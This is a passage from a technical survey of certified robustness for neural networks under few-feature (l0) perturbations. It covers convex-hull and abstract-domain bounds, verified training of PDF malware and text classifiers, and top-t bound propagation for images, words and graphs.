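The margin is 0.25 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the network is robust against every attack on the bit. But the hull of these two values is the interval from 0 to 1, and the margin at x = 0.5 is −0.25. Given this interval, a complete verifier will correctly report a violation, perhaps at x = 0.5. This counterexample is spurious for the actual attack, because the bit can only be 0 or 1.

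In the earlier example of a small network with two inputs, a proof failed because the linear bounds were too weak, and splitting on the sign of one neuron made the proof succeed. Here the violation really occurs within the interval, at 0.5, so tighter bounds cannot remove it. Halving the interval gives [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], which both contain 0.5, and however many times the verifier repeats this, some piece will still contain that point.

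Splitting helps if the verifier uses the fact that x is a bit. The only valid value in [0, 0.49] is 0 and the only one in [0.49, 1] is 1, so each piece shrinks to a single point and both checks succeed. But an input region made of intervals does not specify that x is a bit, so the SAT ReLU benchmark adds a test for non-binary inputs to the network.

Rounding the counterexample is less reliable. In the one-bit case, rounding gives 0 or 1, and running the network on either shows that the counterexample was spurious for that value, but doesn't show that the network is robust. In a larger network, a counterexample might move each of 300 flags by 0.01, and rounding would return the original input.

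Features that can take intermediate values have a similar problem. Consider two pixels that start at 0 and range up to 1, with t = 1 and the margin

m = 0.4 − min(x1, x2).

ReLUs can compute the minimum as x1 − max(0, x1 − x2). An attacker can change only one of the pixels, so the other stays at 0 and m stays at 0.4. The hull also contains (0.5, 0.5), where m is −0.1. Either pixel can take the value 0.5, but the attacker can't set both to it. Checking each pixel's change separately removes this counterexample, because m is 0.4 throughout both cases.

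The hull gives the exact answer if the margin is a concave function of the input, because the minimum over the hull is then at an extreme point, which the attacker can reach. Linear classifiers are the simplest example. The hull loses precision when the margin falls lower between reachable inputs than at any of them, as it does in both examples. This can happen in a ReLU network, and the convex hull theorem does not bound how much lower the margin falls.

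A verifier that uses the hull is still sound, because the hull contains every input in the l0 ball.

### Two relaxations that interact

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) describes the method of Zügner and Günnemann as two separate relaxations. One allows features to take non-integer values, and the other replaces each ReLU with the smallest convex region containing its graph.

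Zügner and Günnemann state a theorem that, once the ReLUs are relaxed, the network has the same minimum margin over the discrete inputs as over the continuous region. The one-bit network, which fits their setting as a graph with one node and one binary feature, is a counterexample to the theorem in that general form. Both of its ReLUs receive values from −0.5 to 0.5. The lowest margin that the relaxed ReLUs allow is 0.25 when x must be 0 or 1, but −0.25 when x can also be 0.5. Zügner and Günnemann's robustness certificates are still sound because the continuous region contains every discrete attack, but allowing fractional features can weaken them.

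Linear bound propagation fails on this network even if its last step optimizes over only the values 0 and 1. Its ReLU relaxations hold for every ReLU input between −0.5 and 0.5, so the linear function it derives lies below g for all x from 0 to 1, including x = 0.5, where g is −0.25. A linear function's value at the midpoint is the average of its values at the two ends, so at least one of those must be −0.25 or lower, whichever slopes the verifier chooses. To avoid this, the verifier has to consider the two values separately before it relaxes the ReLUs.

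### Which abstract domains can express a budget

If two flags both start at 0 and the budget is t = 1, the attacker can reach (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table shows what each domain adds to these three points.

| Domain | Region around the three points | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Box | The whole square | (1, 1) and fractional values |
| Zonotope | The square, a slanted parallelogram or a larger shape | (1, 1) or values outside the range, and fractional values |
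| Polyhedron, star set or constrained zonotope | The triangle between the points | Fractional values only |
| List of separate points | The points themselves | Nothing |

A box cannot express a budget, because the interval for one feature can't depend on the value of another. Plain zonotopes can make features depend on each other through shared noise terms, but the noise terms vary independently, so every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, unlike the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A zonotope that contains these three points and keeps both flags between 0 and 1 must have its centre at (0.5, 0.5), so it also contains (1, 1), the reflection of (0, 0). Moving the centre to (0.5, 0) avoids (1, 1) but adds (1, −1), where one flag is negative.

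Symmetry is not the only obstacle. When three features start in the middle of their ranges and t = 1, the hull is an octahedron. It is symmetric about its centre, but its faces are triangles, and every face of a zonotope must itself be symmetric. (With only two such features, the hull is a diamond, which is a zonotope.)

When the features are binary, a polyhedron or a star set can include the budget t as one more linear inequality. The star set uses one variable pi between 0 and 1 for each feature, requires p1 + … + pk ≤ t, and sets yi to pi if the feature started at 0 or to 1 − pi if it started at 1.

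Constrained zonotopes are zonotopes whose noise terms must satisfy linear equations. If all k flags start at 0, each can be written as yi = 0.5 + 0.5ei, and the budget becomes

e1 + … + ek = t − k + t·s,

where s is an additional noise term between −1 and 1. At s = −1 all flags are 0, and at s = 1 they add up to t.

Grey pixels that start between black and white need two variables each, one for brightening and one for darkening. With pi and ni between 0 and 1,

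yi = xi + (bi − xi)·pi − (xi − ai)·ni,

and the sum of all pi and ni must be at most t. This again gives exactly the hull.

For word replacement, the variables can be weights, one per possible substitute. The weights at each position add up to at most 1, and all the weights together add up to at most t. The earlier example of 20 words with 10 substitutes each needs only 200 weights, although the hull at t = 3 has up to 1.16 million corners. The hull is also tighter than giving each word the smallest box around its substitutes' vectors, because the only points it adds are averages of real words' vectors.

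Existing tools have often used a simpler region than the hull. According to Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, Huang and colleagues' 2019 method for word and character substitutions enclosed the hull in a simplex, the many-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, because Huang and colleagues considered the hull itself infeasible to work with. Behl and colleagues' 2021 method for simplex-shaped inputs can represent the scaled polytope exactly, but doesn't support its intersection with the box.

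A convex region that contains both 0 and 1 also contains 0.5, so none of these convex domains can exclude the fractional points between two flag settings. A list of regions can exclude them, but it needs one entry for every string of bits or, for images, one for every choice of t pixels. Hybrid zonotopes store the same alternatives more compactly by restricting some noise terms to the values −1 and 1, but a solver then has to search through the combinations.

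## First approach: give each changeable feature its own interval

A box around the whole l0 ball fails because the attacker may choose any feature, so every feature needs its full range. Many real actions limit which features can change. Adding pages to a PDF, for example, changes only the features that describe pages. If someone who knows the file format can list the features that each action can change, any verifier that accepts boxes can check one small box per action, with an interval for each listed feature and all others held fixed.

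*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to PDF files that carry an exploit, such as a script that runs when the file opens. Attackers often hide such files by padding them with harmless content. In slides for a conference talk, Chen and colleagues described a malicious PDF that got past Gmail's scanner, with its exploit still working, after 12,188 objects were added to the part of the file that holds its pages.

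### From a tree of objects to a row of bits

A PDF consists of objects that refer to one another, and a parser can arrange them as a tree. The subtrees directly below the root include Pages, Metadata and OpenAction, which specifies what the reader program should do on opening the file. The classifier takes its features from an earlier detector called Hidost. Each feature is 1 if the file contains a particular path through the tree and 0 if not. The training files yielded 3,514 paths in 42 subtrees, and each subtree's paths occupy consecutive positions in the feature vector.

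Inserting objects into a subtree can add paths but not remove any, so within that subtree's range each 0 may become 1 and each 1 stays 1. Deletion can only remove paths, so each 1 may become 0 and each 0 stays 0. Every feature outside the range stays fixed.

A small version has ten features, with three in Metadata, five in Pages and two in OpenAction. A question mark stands for the interval from 0 to 1.

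| Action | Metadata | Pages | OpenAction | Bit strings in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original file) | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 | 1 |
| Insert under Pages | 0 1 0 | 1 1 ? ? ? | 1 1 | 8 |
| Delete under Pages | 0 1 0 | ? ? 0 0 0 | 1 1 | 4 |
| Insert under Metadata | ? 1 ? | 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 | 4 |
| Insert anywhere | ? 1 ? | 1 1 ? ? ? | 1 1 | 32 |

In the real classifier, Pages has 1,195 features, so inserting pages could flip up to 1,195 bits, while changing Metadata flips at most four. Under an l0 budget, the first would count as a much larger attack, although both may take a malware author the same effort. Chen and colleagues therefore measure changes by subtree distance, the number of subtrees directly below the root in which two files differ. The size of those subtrees doesn't matter, so each of these changes has a subtree distance of 1.

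They then define five robustness properties. The classifier satisfies a property for a given malicious file if it labels every input in the corresponding boxes as malicious.

| Property | What the attacker may do | Boxes per test file |
|---|---|---|
| A | Delete anything within one subtree | 4.6 on average |
| B | Insert anything within one subtree | 42 |
| C | Delete anything within two subtrees | 9.9 on average |
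| D | Insert anything within 41 subtrees | 42 |
| E | Insert anything within all 42 subtrees | 1 |

Deletion needs few boxes because a typical malicious file has only about five subtrees to delete from. Insertion needs the fewest boxes when either very few subtrees or all 42 are chosen. Choosing any two of the 42 would take 861 boxes per file, and choosing any five would take 850,668. Choosing all 42 takes one box, which contains all the others. Property E therefore takes the least computation to check of the insertion properties, but it is also the hardest to satisfy, because the classifier has to recognize the malware whatever benign content surrounds it.

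### Training a network to pass the check

Chen and colleagues check each box with symbolic interval analysis, a form of linear bound propagation. They use it to compute an upper bound on the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier is, over all inputs in the box.

The same bound serves as a training signal. For each malicious file, training minimizes

(loss on the file itself) + (upper bound on the loss anywhere in the box).

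Gradient descent can lower the second term by making the network more robust or by changing its weights to tighten the bounds. Training alternates between small batches of files for ordinary accuracy and small batches for each property. The network has two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs. Training it on properties A and B took 84 minutes, while ordinary training took less than a minute.

The table gives results in per cent. The last five columns show verified robust accuracy, the share of malicious test files for which the analysis proves the property.

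| Model | Accuracy | False positives | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.95 | 0.07 | 90.25 | 0 | 49.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on example attacks for A and B | 99.92 | 0.15 | 98.51 | 0 | 87.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Monotonic trees | 99.04 | 1.78 | 7.67 | 99.04 | 0 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| Verified training on A and B | 99.74 | 0.56 | 99.68 | 91.86 | 85.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Verified training on E | 99.14 | 1.93 | 62.68 | 91.86 | 6.12 | 99.21 | 99.21 |
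| Verified training on A, B and E | 99.15 | 1.89 | 99.03 | 99.00 | 58.58 | 88.96 | 88.99 |

The paper's headline figure of 92.27% verified robust accuracy is the A and B model's average over properties A, B and C. That model's verified accuracy is zero for both D and E. Here the zeros reflect real weakness, because a gradient attack that obeyed the rules of D or E evaded the model on every file.

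Training for robustness increased false alarms. The ordinarily trained model wrongly flagged about 2 of the 2,698 benign test files, the A and B model about 15, and the model trained on all three properties about 51. The number rises with the size of the boxes because malware padded with enough benign content has features close to those of a benign file. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier attempt in which retraining a PDF classifier on evasive malware raised its false positive rate to as much as 85%.

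The monotonic trees have high verified robustness against insertions without any bound propagation. They are decision trees constrained so that adding a path never makes a file look more benign. If they detect a malicious file, they therefore also detect every version of it with added content. Deleting content can still make a file look more benign, and the trees have almost no verified robustness against deletions.

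Attacks can fail even when verified accuracy is zero. For the model trained on example attacks, the analysis didn't prove property B for any file. Yet 84.6% of files survived a gradient attack restricted to that property, so either the bounds are too loose or the attack is too weak.

The bounds are too loose in at least one case. For the model trained on E, the analysis proved property E for 99.21% of files but property B for only 91.86%. E's single box contains all of B's boxes by definition, so a proof of E also proves B, and the true figure for B must be at least 99.21%. A smaller box doesn't always produce a better linear bound, because the lines around each ReLU also change with the box. The 91.86% for the A and B model could be an underestimate too, since the gradient attack restricted to B failed on 99.97% of that model's files.

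### Attackers who ignore the properties

A malware author can delete an object from one subtree and add an object to another. Neither property A nor property B covers the resulting file, so a classifier proven to satisfy both could still be evaded this way. Chen and colleagues argue that the training should still make evasion harder, because attacks build their changes out of insertions and deletions. They tested this with attacks that the properties don't restrict.

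One attack was a genetic search that started from 495 malicious PDFs, changed them by random insertions, deletions and replacements, and ran the results in a sandbox to check that they were still malicious. It eventually evaded the A and B model on every file, but needed up to 43 mutations and 475 changed features to do so. Two mutations and 133 changed features were enough to evade the ordinary network. Spreading the changes over different subtrees reduced the median number of mutations needed against the A and B model from 11 to 8.

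For the monotonic trees, Chen and colleagues wrote an attack that moves the exploit to another place in the file where it can still run. After a single move, the trees detected only 29.7% of the files, and changing at most ten features was enough to evade them on every file. A combination of moving and spreading was less effective against the model trained on A, B and E, which still detected 44% of the files after three weeks. The search had stalled by then, but a better one might evade the model on more files.

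Another attack starts from a benign file and inserts the malicious code into it. None of the properties covers this, since they all start from a malicious file. The A and B model detected none of the 250 files made this way, while the model trained on all three properties detected 50.8% and the monotonic trees detected 48.8%.

A gradient attack that flips feature bits directly looks much more powerful than it is, because few of the altered bit strings correspond to working malware. It evaded the ordinary network on every file with at most 19 flips, while the A and B model still recognized 7.38% of the files after 200,000 steps. When Chen and colleagues turned 495 of the altered bit strings back into PDFs and counted only files that were still malicious, the networks' average robust accuracy rose from 0.62% to 94.25%.

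*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) independently tested a reproduced classifier whose accuracy and false positive rate match those of the A, B and E model. A gradient attack that flips bits without regard to the properties reduced the classifier's accuracy on attacked files to zero, and a genetic attack reduced it to 81%. These results don't contradict the proofs, and Chen and colleagues had already found that 68 flips were enough to defeat the A, B and E model everywhere.

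The results on unaltered files are more worrying. On a newer collection, the reproduced classifier wrongly flagged about a quarter of roughly 24,000 benign PDFs. Another robust classifier also tested, which relies on features that experts had linked to malicious behaviour, flagged about an eighth. Liu and colleagues were promoting their own detector, but a 25% false positive rate would make the classifier unusable in most settings. Verified training had constrained the classifier only on variants of malicious files.

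### Why counts do not suit the method

Hidost's features limit how much an attacker can change with one action. Inserting pages can change at most 1,195 bits, and only from 0 to 1, no matter how many pages the attacker inserts. Another detector, PDFrate, uses 202 features, including counts of pages, keywords and image pixels. One insertion can raise the page count to the largest integer the program can store and increase many other counts too.

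A box can represent this, but its sides would be billions of units long. Suppose a network's malicious score exceeds its benign score by 3, and each additional page lowers this margin by 0.001. Adding slightly more than 3,000 pages changes the label. If the maximum count is about 2.1 billion, the margin can fall by about 2.1 million. More precise verification wouldn't help, because an attacker can add those pages. To resist this attack, the network would have to ignore the page count, or the count's effect would have to level off.

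*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* reports that an attacker could set one sixth of PDFrate's features freely and increase another sixth. These changes reduced PDFrate's scores for 100 malicious files from almost 100% to a median of about 33%.

### A box around each word

Text classifiers have a similar structure, because each word position has its own group of features. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave every word a list of permitted replacements, taken from up to eight neighbours in a word embedding space that keeps antonyms apart. They then used a language model to remove replacements that made the text implausible.

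For each position, the verifier then draws the smallest box that contains the vectors of all permitted words. If "film" is (0.2, 0.7), "movie" is (0.4, 0.5) and "picture" is (0.3, 0.9), the intervals are 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.9. All positions may change at once. Film reviews in the IMDB dataset have a median of 10³¹ variants, and the boxes for a review's positions combine into a single box that covers all of its variants.

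Jia and colleagues used plain interval bound propagation, adding rules for the multiplications and softmax functions found in language networks. For example, the smallest and largest values of a product of two intervals are among the four products of their endpoints. Checking 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while a genetic attack on them took more than three hours.

Like Chen and colleagues, they trained the network against its own bounds. Standard word vectors often scatter a word's replacements, leaving the smallest box around them mostly empty. They therefore passed each vector through a learned layer and drew the box around the outputs, so that training could move replacements closer together and align them with the axes. Without this step, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data.

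With this method, their best convolutional network had 74.2% certified accuracy on IMDB reviews and 75.0% accuracy under the genetic attack, so its exact robust accuracy on those reviews lies between these two figures. An ordinary network of the same kind had 0.1% certified accuracy and 7.9% accuracy under attack. Training on random replacements raised accuracy under attack to 35.2% but certified accuracy only to 0.3%. The robust network's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, compared with 89% for the ordinary one.

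Giving all neighbouring words the same vector would be a simpler way to make a network robust to replacements, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours connect 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so all of these would share one vector.

The good results depend on training for interval bounds and on fairly shallow networks. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), Huang and colleagues certified networks against word and character changes. They found that the bounds were very loose for networks without such training, possibly because the vectors of permitted replacements are far apart.

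This gets worse in deeper networks. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the standard rule for one linear layer. If each input can move by up to ε in either direction, the outputs can move by up to |W|ε, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weight matrix W. Effects that would cancel in the real network therefore add up in the bounds, layer after layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable interval result for BERT, a much deeper language network.

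### Intervals in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on text has kept the assumption that every word may change but looked for other ways to bound the effect. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) limits how strongly the output can respond to each input coordinate. If coordinate j can change by at most rj and the output's slope in that direction never exceeds Mj, the output can change by at most

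M1·r1 + M2·r2 + … + Mk·rk.

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds a second sum that bounds the curvature. Adding this positive term can only loosen the bound, because the slopes Mj already hold for every permitted input and the first sum is therefore valid by itself. The paper nonetheless presents the result as a tighter certificate. Penalizing curvature may still improve training. The reported "certified" accuracies of up to 90.7% were measured under particular attacks, so they don't guarantee robustness to other attacks.

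In experiments by Bouri and colleagues, an interval-trained convolutional network reached 81.7% accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews and about 76% under each of three attacks, close to Jia and colleagues' earlier results. The comparison is rough because Bouri and colleagues describe the 76% as a share of the reviews that the network had classified correctly, while Jia and colleagues counted all reviews.

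The intervals can also be sized without using a list of words. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies a text classifier when every coordinate at every position can move by up to a small amount δ. In one set of experiments δ was 0.0001, well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a character missing. The resulting region may not contain any altered text, even though it allows changes at all positions at once. At δ = 0.005 the region begins to include typical synonyms.

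Some recent certificates for tabular data and malware use randomized smoothing instead of intervals. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) applies it to categorical columns, and *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) to Windows programs.

### Every combination at once

A box over a group of m changeable bits permits all 2^m combinations. Suppose the margin is 1 and flipping any of ten bits lowers it by 0.2. The minimum margin over the box is −1, so verification fails. But an attacker who can flip only three of the bits can't lower the margin below 0.4, so the network is robust for t = 3.

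The box of intervals doesn't limit how many bits flip, and whether this matters depends on the attack. Inserting pages into a PDF can flip a thousand bits as easily as three, so a limit would weaken the guarantee without describing the attacker any better. Within one subtree, the box loses little by ignoring the count, although it also admits some combinations that break the exploit, such as a script without the entry that makes it run.

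An attacker may want to change only a few words of a text so that readers don't notice. Jia and colleagues found attacks that fooled an ordinary network by replacing as many as 15 words in a review, and a small budget would rule these out. But the genetic attack either fooled their robust network by changing a couple of words or failed altogether, so a budget of two or three words would have stopped few of the successful attacks on it.

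Intervals can't represent a limit on how many features the attacker changes, even when that limit is small. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) describes how to draw a box around all texts within k character replacements. As with pixels, the box for k = 1 is the same as the box when every character may change.

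## Second approach: bound the total effect of a limited number of changes

Making linear bound propagation account for a limit on the number of input changes only requires changing how the verifier optimizes a linear function over the input region. For an l0 ball, this optimization takes little more than sorting.

### Adding up the largest contributions

Suppose the verifier has bounded a neuron, or the margin, from below by a linear function with weights w1, …, wk. Let x be the original input and let feature i range from ai to bi. Leaving out any constant, the function's value at a permitted input y is

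w1·y1 + … + wk·yk = (w1·x1 + … + wk·xk) + w1(y1 − x1) + … + wk(yk − xk).

The bracket is the value at the original input, and each later term is the contribution of one feature. An unchanged feature contributes zero. A changed feature lowers the function most at one end of its range, so its lowest contribution is

di = min( wi(ai − xi), wi(bi − xi) ),

which is never positive. Over a box, the minimum of the function is its value at x plus all k of these numbers. Over the l0 ball B(x, t), it is the value at x plus the t lowest of them. No input in the ball can do better, because at most t of its terms differ from zero and none is below its di. The attacker can also reach this minimum by moving those t features to the right ends of their ranges. This is the top-t bound, and the upper bound works the same way with the t highest contributions.

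The bound is also exact over the convex hull of the ball, because every point there is a weighted average of inputs in the ball.

Finding the t lowest of k numbers takes time proportional to k, and so does adding up all k. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen built the top-t bound into GPUPoly, a linear bound verifier that runs on a GPU, and measured about the same running time as with boxes.

For a binary feature, the formula reduces to a choice between flipping and not flipping. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 contributes wi, and flipping it from 1 to 0 contributes −wi, but any flip that would raise the function's value counts as zero. If the attacker can only switch bits on, as when a malware author adds content to a file, the verifier excludes flips from 1 to 0.

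### A worked example

In an example from Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, a network has three inputs that range from −1 to 1. The original input is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), and the budget is t = 2. One hidden neuron computes 2y1 − 3y2 + 7y3, which is 3.95 at the original input.

| Input | Starting value | Weight | Lowest contribution | Highest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | −0.3 | 2 | 2 × (−0.7) = −1.4 | 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 |
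| y2 | 0 | −3 | −3 × 1 = −3 | −3 × (−1) = 3 |
| y3 | 0.65 | 7 | 7 × (−1.65) = −11.55 | 7 × 0.35 = 2.45 |

The next table compares three input regions: the box, the l0 ball, and the scaled l1-like polytope whose intersection with the box is the convex hull of the l0 ball.

| Region | Lower bound | Upper bound | Largest error of the ReLU's upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 3.95 − 1.4 − 3 − 11.55 = −12 | 12 | 6.0 |
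| l0 ball (top-t) | 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6 | 9.55 | 5.0 |
| l1-like polytope | 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15 | 9.95 | 6.5 |

The polytope allows an attacker to use the whole budget on one feature, so its bound is t times the lowest contribution. Reaching −19.15 would require y3 to fall to −2.65, far outside its range. The polytope gives a looser lower bound than the box but a tighter upper bound. The top-t bound is never looser than either, because the sum of the t lowest contributions is at least the sum of all of them and at least t times the lowest.

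The bounds also affect later layers, because they determine how the verifier relaxes the neuron's ReLU. The relaxation's upper line is furthest from the ReLU's graph at zero, where the gap is −ul/(u − l), shown in the last column. When this gap is smaller, the verifier gets a more accurate linear function for the next layer and again applies the top-t bound to that function.

The network combines this neuron with a second one, and the aim is to prove that the network's output is never negative. Over the box, the output's bounds are −1 and 32, so the proof fails. It also fails over the polytope. With top-t, the bounds are 0.05 and 31.15, so the proof succeeds.

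The top-t bound is exact only for the linear function it is applied to. The ReLU relaxations used to derive that function still lose precision, and for many networks the resulting bound is too loose even at t = 1.

### Colour pixels and other groups

Since a colour pixel counts as one feature, the verifier adds up the lowest contributions of its channels and sorts the pixels by these sums. If a pixel's channels start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their weights are 1, −2 and 3, their lowest contributions are −0.2, −1 and −2.7, so the pixel's contribution is −3.9.

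Sorting the channels separately and adding the t lowest would give an unsound bound for a budget of t pixels, because the attacker can change up to 3t channels. Adding the 3t lowest would give a sound but looser bound, because these channels may belong to as many as 3t different pixels.

The same calculation works for any grouping of features. In the PDF classifier of the previous section, checking insertions into any five of 42 subtrees would take 850,668 boxes per file. If the verifier treated each subtree as a pixel and its features as channels, one top-t bound with t = 5 would cover all of these choices. This bound would usually be looser than the separate boxes because its ReLU relaxations would have to hold for every choice of subtrees at once.

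### Two budgets on a graph

Zügner and Günnemann used this kind of sum in 2019 for graph networks. Their attacker may flip at most t binary features in total and at most q at any one node. In a network with one hidden layer, the predicted label of a node depends on the features of every node within two links of it.

The verifier sorts the contributions at each node and keeps the q largest, then pools and sorts those and adds up the t largest. Suppose the possible reductions of the margin are 5, 4 and 1 at one node, 3 and 2 at a second, and 1 at a third. With q = 1 and t = 2, the verifier keeps 5, 3 and 1, and the total effect is 5 + 3 = 8. Without the limit per node, it would be 5 + 4 = 9.

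This gives the tightest possible bounds for neurons in the first hidden layer. Zügner and Günnemann use interval arithmetic for any deeper hidden layers. They then bound the final margin using the dual of a linear program, a companion problem in which every permitted solution gives a valid lower bound. Computing this bound resembles linear bound propagation and ends with the same two-stage sum. The verifier can tune the lower lines of the ReLU relaxations or use default slopes. On their networks, which had one hidden layer, tuning raised the average largest certified budget by only 0.18 to 2.3 flips, depending on the dataset.

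The sum also identifies the flips that look most harmful, which can be tried as an attack. For ordinarily trained networks, the proofs and attacks together left at most 30% of nodes undecided at any budget. On Citeseer, a citation dataset, they showed that 17% of nodes were robust at t = 12 and about two thirds were not.

These proofs treat every node as a separate target. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) applies polyhedra to attacks with the same two limits. It distinguishes an attacker who can change the graph differently for each target from one who must use one set of changes for all targets. A proof against the first attacker also covers the second, so the share of nodes proven robust one at a time is a lower bound on the share that keep their labels under any one set of allowed changes.

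In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, the user can also give edits different costs, such as a higher cost for inserting a feature than for deleting one. Certified accuracy rose significantly when insertions cost more. This is expected because the attacker can then make fewer insertions within the same budget, and it doesn't mean that the bound or the network has improved.

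When some edits use more of the budget than others, choosing the most harmful set that fits is a knapsack problem, and taking the largest contributions first may no longer give the optimum. If every insertion uses one fixed amount and every deletion another, the verifier can try each number of insertions that fits the budget, fill the remainder with the most harmful deletions, and keep the worst total.

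### Budgets with interval arithmetic

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, were mainly concerned with patches, which are small squares of adjacent pixels. In a preliminary experiment, they also certified networks against changes to t scattered pixels by modifying the first layer of interval bound propagation. Each first-layer neuron gets the bounds

value at x ± (sum of the t largest |wi|),

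and later layers use the ordinary interval rules.

This bound is looser than the top-t bound because it allows every pixel to move by a full 1 in both directions. If a black pixel has value 0 and weight 4, changing it can raise the neuron's value by up to 4 but can't lower it, yet the formula also allows for a decrease of 4. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's version removes this slack by using how far each pixel can actually move in each direction.

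Interval arithmetic loses more precision after the first layer. Suppose two pixels, x1 and x2, start at 0, two neurons copy them, and the next layer adds the neurons. If only one pixel may change (t = 1), either neuron can reach 1, but not both at once. Interval arithmetic still gives the sum an upper bound of 2, which would require changing both pixels. Linear bound propagation keeps the sum as x1 + x2 until it applies the top-t bound, so it finds the correct maximum of 1.

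Convolutional networks pose a further problem because each neuron in their first layer takes input from only a small window of the image. If the window is 3 × 3 pixels and t is 9 or more, the t largest weights include every weight in the window, so limiting the number of changes does not tighten that neuron's bounds. Chiang and colleagues enlarged the windows to 11 × 11, but fully connected networks still had much higher certified accuracy, at 90.8% versus 75.9% on MNIST and 25.6% versus 13.8% on CIFAR-10.

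They trained the networks against these bounds and compared the results with random ablation, which certifies a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the image. The table gives percentages.

| Dataset | t | Interval bounds: accuracy | Interval bounds: certified | Random ablation: accuracy | Random ablation: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 98.4 | 96.0 | 96.7 | 90.3 |
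| MNIST | 4 | 97.8 | 90.8 | 96.7 | 79.1 |
| MNIST | 10 | 95.2 | 86.8 | 96.7 | 29.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 48.4 | 40.0 | 78.3 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 42.2 | 31.2 | 78.3 | 61.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 37.0 | 25.6 | 78.3 | 45.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the interval-trained networks were inaccurate even before any attack, though they were also much smaller than the network used for random ablation. The CIFAR-10 guarantees may also be weaker than they look, because the formula as written adds single weights rather than the combined weights of a pixel's channels. For colour images, t would therefore limit the number of colour values changed rather than the number of pixels.

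The formula is now mainly of historical interest, but its MNIST results are still strong. In 2026, Deng and colleagues tested five MNIST networks, each on 100 images, that had been trained for few-pixel robustness. At t = 6, known attacks ruled out all but 46 to 68 of the images, so robust accuracy could be at most 46% to 68%. Chiang and colleagues' network has a certified accuracy of 86.8% at t = 10. The comparison is rough because the test images and training budgets differ, but a crude bound can evidently give strong guarantees if the network is trained to satisfy it.

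### Any architecture, and budgets for words

Researchers originally had to derive and implement linear bounds separately for each type of network, as Zügner and Günnemann did in their work on graphs. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) automated this in the library auto_LiRPA, described in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. The library represents a network as a graph of operations and has a rule for each operation that turns a linear bound in terms of its result into one in terms of its inputs. It applies these rules backwards from the output to derive bounds for any network built from supported operations, much as standard software derives gradients.

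For l0 balls, the library uses the top-t sum. According to Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, the 2020 version of this rule assumes features between 0 and 1 with a single channel. Deng and colleagues also say it selects single entries rather than pixels. A user would therefore need a budget of 3t entries to cover t colour pixels, with the loss of precision described above.

The library also handles texts in which an attacker may replace at most t words. When a linear bound reaches the input, it is a sum with one term per position, and each term depends only on the vector of the word there. The verifier can therefore evaluate the term for each permitted word instead of drawing a box around the words' vectors. In the earlier example, the vectors were (0.2, 0.7) for "film", (0.4, 0.5) for "movie" and (0.3, 0.9) for "picture". If both coordinates have weight 1, the term is 0.9, 0.9 and 1.2 for the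 three words, so replacing "film" can't lower the bound. Over the box, the term's minimum is 0.7, at (0.2, 0.5), which isn't the vector of any of the three words.

Xu and colleagues then optimize over the budget by dynamic programming. Let G(i, j) be the lowest total for the first i positions with at most j replacements. Position i either keeps its word or uses up one replacement, so

G(i, j) = min( G(i − 1, j) + value of the original word, G(i − 1, j − 1) + lowest value of a replacement ).

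For a text of n words, the answer is G(n, t), and the table has roughly n × t entries. Because the positions contribute independently, we can get the same result by sorting the largest reductions available at each position and adding the top t. Dynamic programming is useful when some replacements count more than others toward the limit t, or when the choice at one position restricts the choice at the next.

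In 2019, Huang and colleagues combined interval bounds with a simplex, which imposes such a budget more loosely. The simplest way to construct such a simplex is to take each one-word replacement and move t times as far from the original text in the same direction. With 20 words and 10 substitutes each, this gives 201 corners including the original text, far fewer than the hull has.

But a simplex like this has the same weakness as the l1-like polytope, since it allows the most harmful replacement to count t times. If the three most harmful replacements, at different positions, lower a linear function by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, an attacker with t = 3 can lower it by 0.8, while the simplex allows a reduction of 1.5. Having few corners is no longer an advantage, because sorting or dynamic programming gives the exact result without listing them.

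### Training against the bound

The top-t bound can be used in training, like the bounds used to train the PDF and text classifiers. The sum changes gradually as the network's weights change, even when one feature replaces another among the t largest. The training loss uses the lower bounds on the margins instead of the ordinary margins. Chiang and colleagues start with a range of zero for each changed pixel and widen it gradually, because training against the full range from the start is unstable.

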